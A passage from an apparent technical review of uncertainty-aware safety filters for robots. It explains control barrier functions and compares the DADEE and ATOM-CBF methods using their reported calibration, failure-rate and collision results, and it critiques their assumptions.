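A robot can also adjust the threshold during use. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a threshold for ensemble uncertainty in advance, and its robot avoids regions where uncertainty exceeds it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) argues that this can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but safe places, and adjusts its switching threshold according to recent prediction errors. But the robot must make and be able to measure those errors before it can adjust, so the adjustment may come too late if the first error causes a crash.

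### Control barrier functions

A threshold switches abruptly between two behaviours, whereas a control barrier function can increase caution gradually. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. In a simple version, the controller allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. Let h be the distance to a wall minus half a metre, with k equal to 1 per second. When h is 2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. When h is 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the boundary the robot may not approach at all. A safety filter takes the planner's command and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this condition.

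To check the condition, the filter needs the robot's state and a prediction of how each command will change it. If a network supplies either one, its errors can make an unsafe command pass the check.

### DADEE: uncertainty about the robot's own movement

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, applied a barrier function to a simulated wheeled robot that learned how its commands affected its movement while it circled a couch. Write B for the rate of change of h plus k × h, which must not be negative. Their filter requires

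mean of B − z × standard deviation of B ≥ fixed margin

The factor z depends on the required probability of safety, p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.

DADEE calculates the variance in three steps:

1. Train several networks on squared error, with a penalty that pulls each one's weights towards its own random values. This is called an anchored ensemble.
2. Record the squared errors of the ensemble's average on the training data, and train another network to predict them.
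3. For a new input, add the predicted squared error to the members' disagreement.

Ataei and Dhiman combined ensemble disagreement with an error network because disagreement leaves out the noise on familiar inputs, while the error network has no errors to learn from on unfamiliar ones. They tested the combination on a noisy curve with a gap in the training data. The table shows the calibration error (lower is better).

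| Method | Inside the training ranges | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Direct error estimate | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Variance head | 0.114 | 0.261 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |

The ensemble has a large error inside the training ranges partly because it lacks variance heads, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues include in their recipe. An anchored ensemble with a variance head scored 0.122 and 0.199.

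When the filter ignored uncertainty in the robot test, 24.2% of the steps with an active barrier condition failed.

| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 8.9% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Direct error estimate | 21.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Anchored ensemble | 5.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| DADEE | 4.4% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

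At p = 0.5, z is zero, so the uncertainty has no effect on the condition. The anchored ensemble's failure rate was already far below 24.2% there, probably because its average prediction was more accurate than a single network's. The rate fell further, to 0.4%, at p = 0.9, which suggests that the wider margin also helped. Adding the error network made little difference, and the anchored ensemble alone did better at p = 0.6 and 0.7.

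If the uncertainty is too large for any command to satisfy the condition, the controller retrains on the same data. If that fails, it scales the uncertainty down until some command is allowed. The robot can therefore lose part of its safety margin when its networks disagree most. Braking might be safer for a slow wheeled robot, but Ataei and Dhiman did not test it. Their guarantee also covers only one time step and assumes that the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

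### ATOM-CBF: uncertainty about what the sensors show

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, addressed errors in perception. A network estimates the distance and direction of an obstacle from sensor data, and disagreement among five such networks determines how much error the filter must allow for:

1. Calculate the disagreement on familiar measurements that were not used for training, and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average.
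2. For each remaining measurement, divide the actual error by the disagreement. Keep the largest ratio for distance and the largest for direction.
3. In use, multiply these ratios by the current disagreement to get an error margin.
4. Choose the command closest to the planner's that satisfies a stricter barrier condition, which allows for an error of that size.

Yun and Azizan use the largest ratio instead of a conformal threshold because the conformal guarantee would not hold on unfamiliar measurements. They claim only that their method worked in simulation. The method still relies on the assumption that the error grows no faster than the disagreement, and this assumption fails when all five networks make the same mistake. The first step may also discard confident mistakes, where the disagreement was unusually low but the error was not.

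They trained the networks for a small simulated racing car on laser scans of round obstacles, then tested the car on much larger squares, triangles and stars. They tried both the ensemble and SCOD, the curvature method for a single network. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
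| Margin from ensemble disagreement | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |

Both margins prevented every collision, but the ensemble's left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. The ensemble's disagreement was often at least ten times higher on the new obstacles than on familiar ones, while SCOD's score was only about 2.5 times higher on average. Yun and Azizan's use of variance to measure disagreement may have added to the problem, because tripling the distance between the members' predictions makes the margin nine times as large. On familiar data, the average disagreement gives a distance margin of about 0.18 metres. A tenfold rise in disagreement increases the margin to 1.8 metres, whereas a margin based on the standard deviation would grow only to about 0.6 metres.

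The margins could be the wrong size even when there were no collisions. With SCOD, the true distance was within the margin only 20.6% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the ensemble. The filter was also given the size of each obstacle, which a robot might not have for an unfamiliar object. If no command met the stricter condition that included the margin, the filter could violate it at a high penalty.

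Yun and Azizan also tested a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. They trained its networks on a sphere in clear, high-contrast scenes and tested them on a cube in simulated fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without an error margin and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. The planner was designed to steer the robot into the obstacle and gave it no goal to reach, so a robot that stood still would also have had no collisions.
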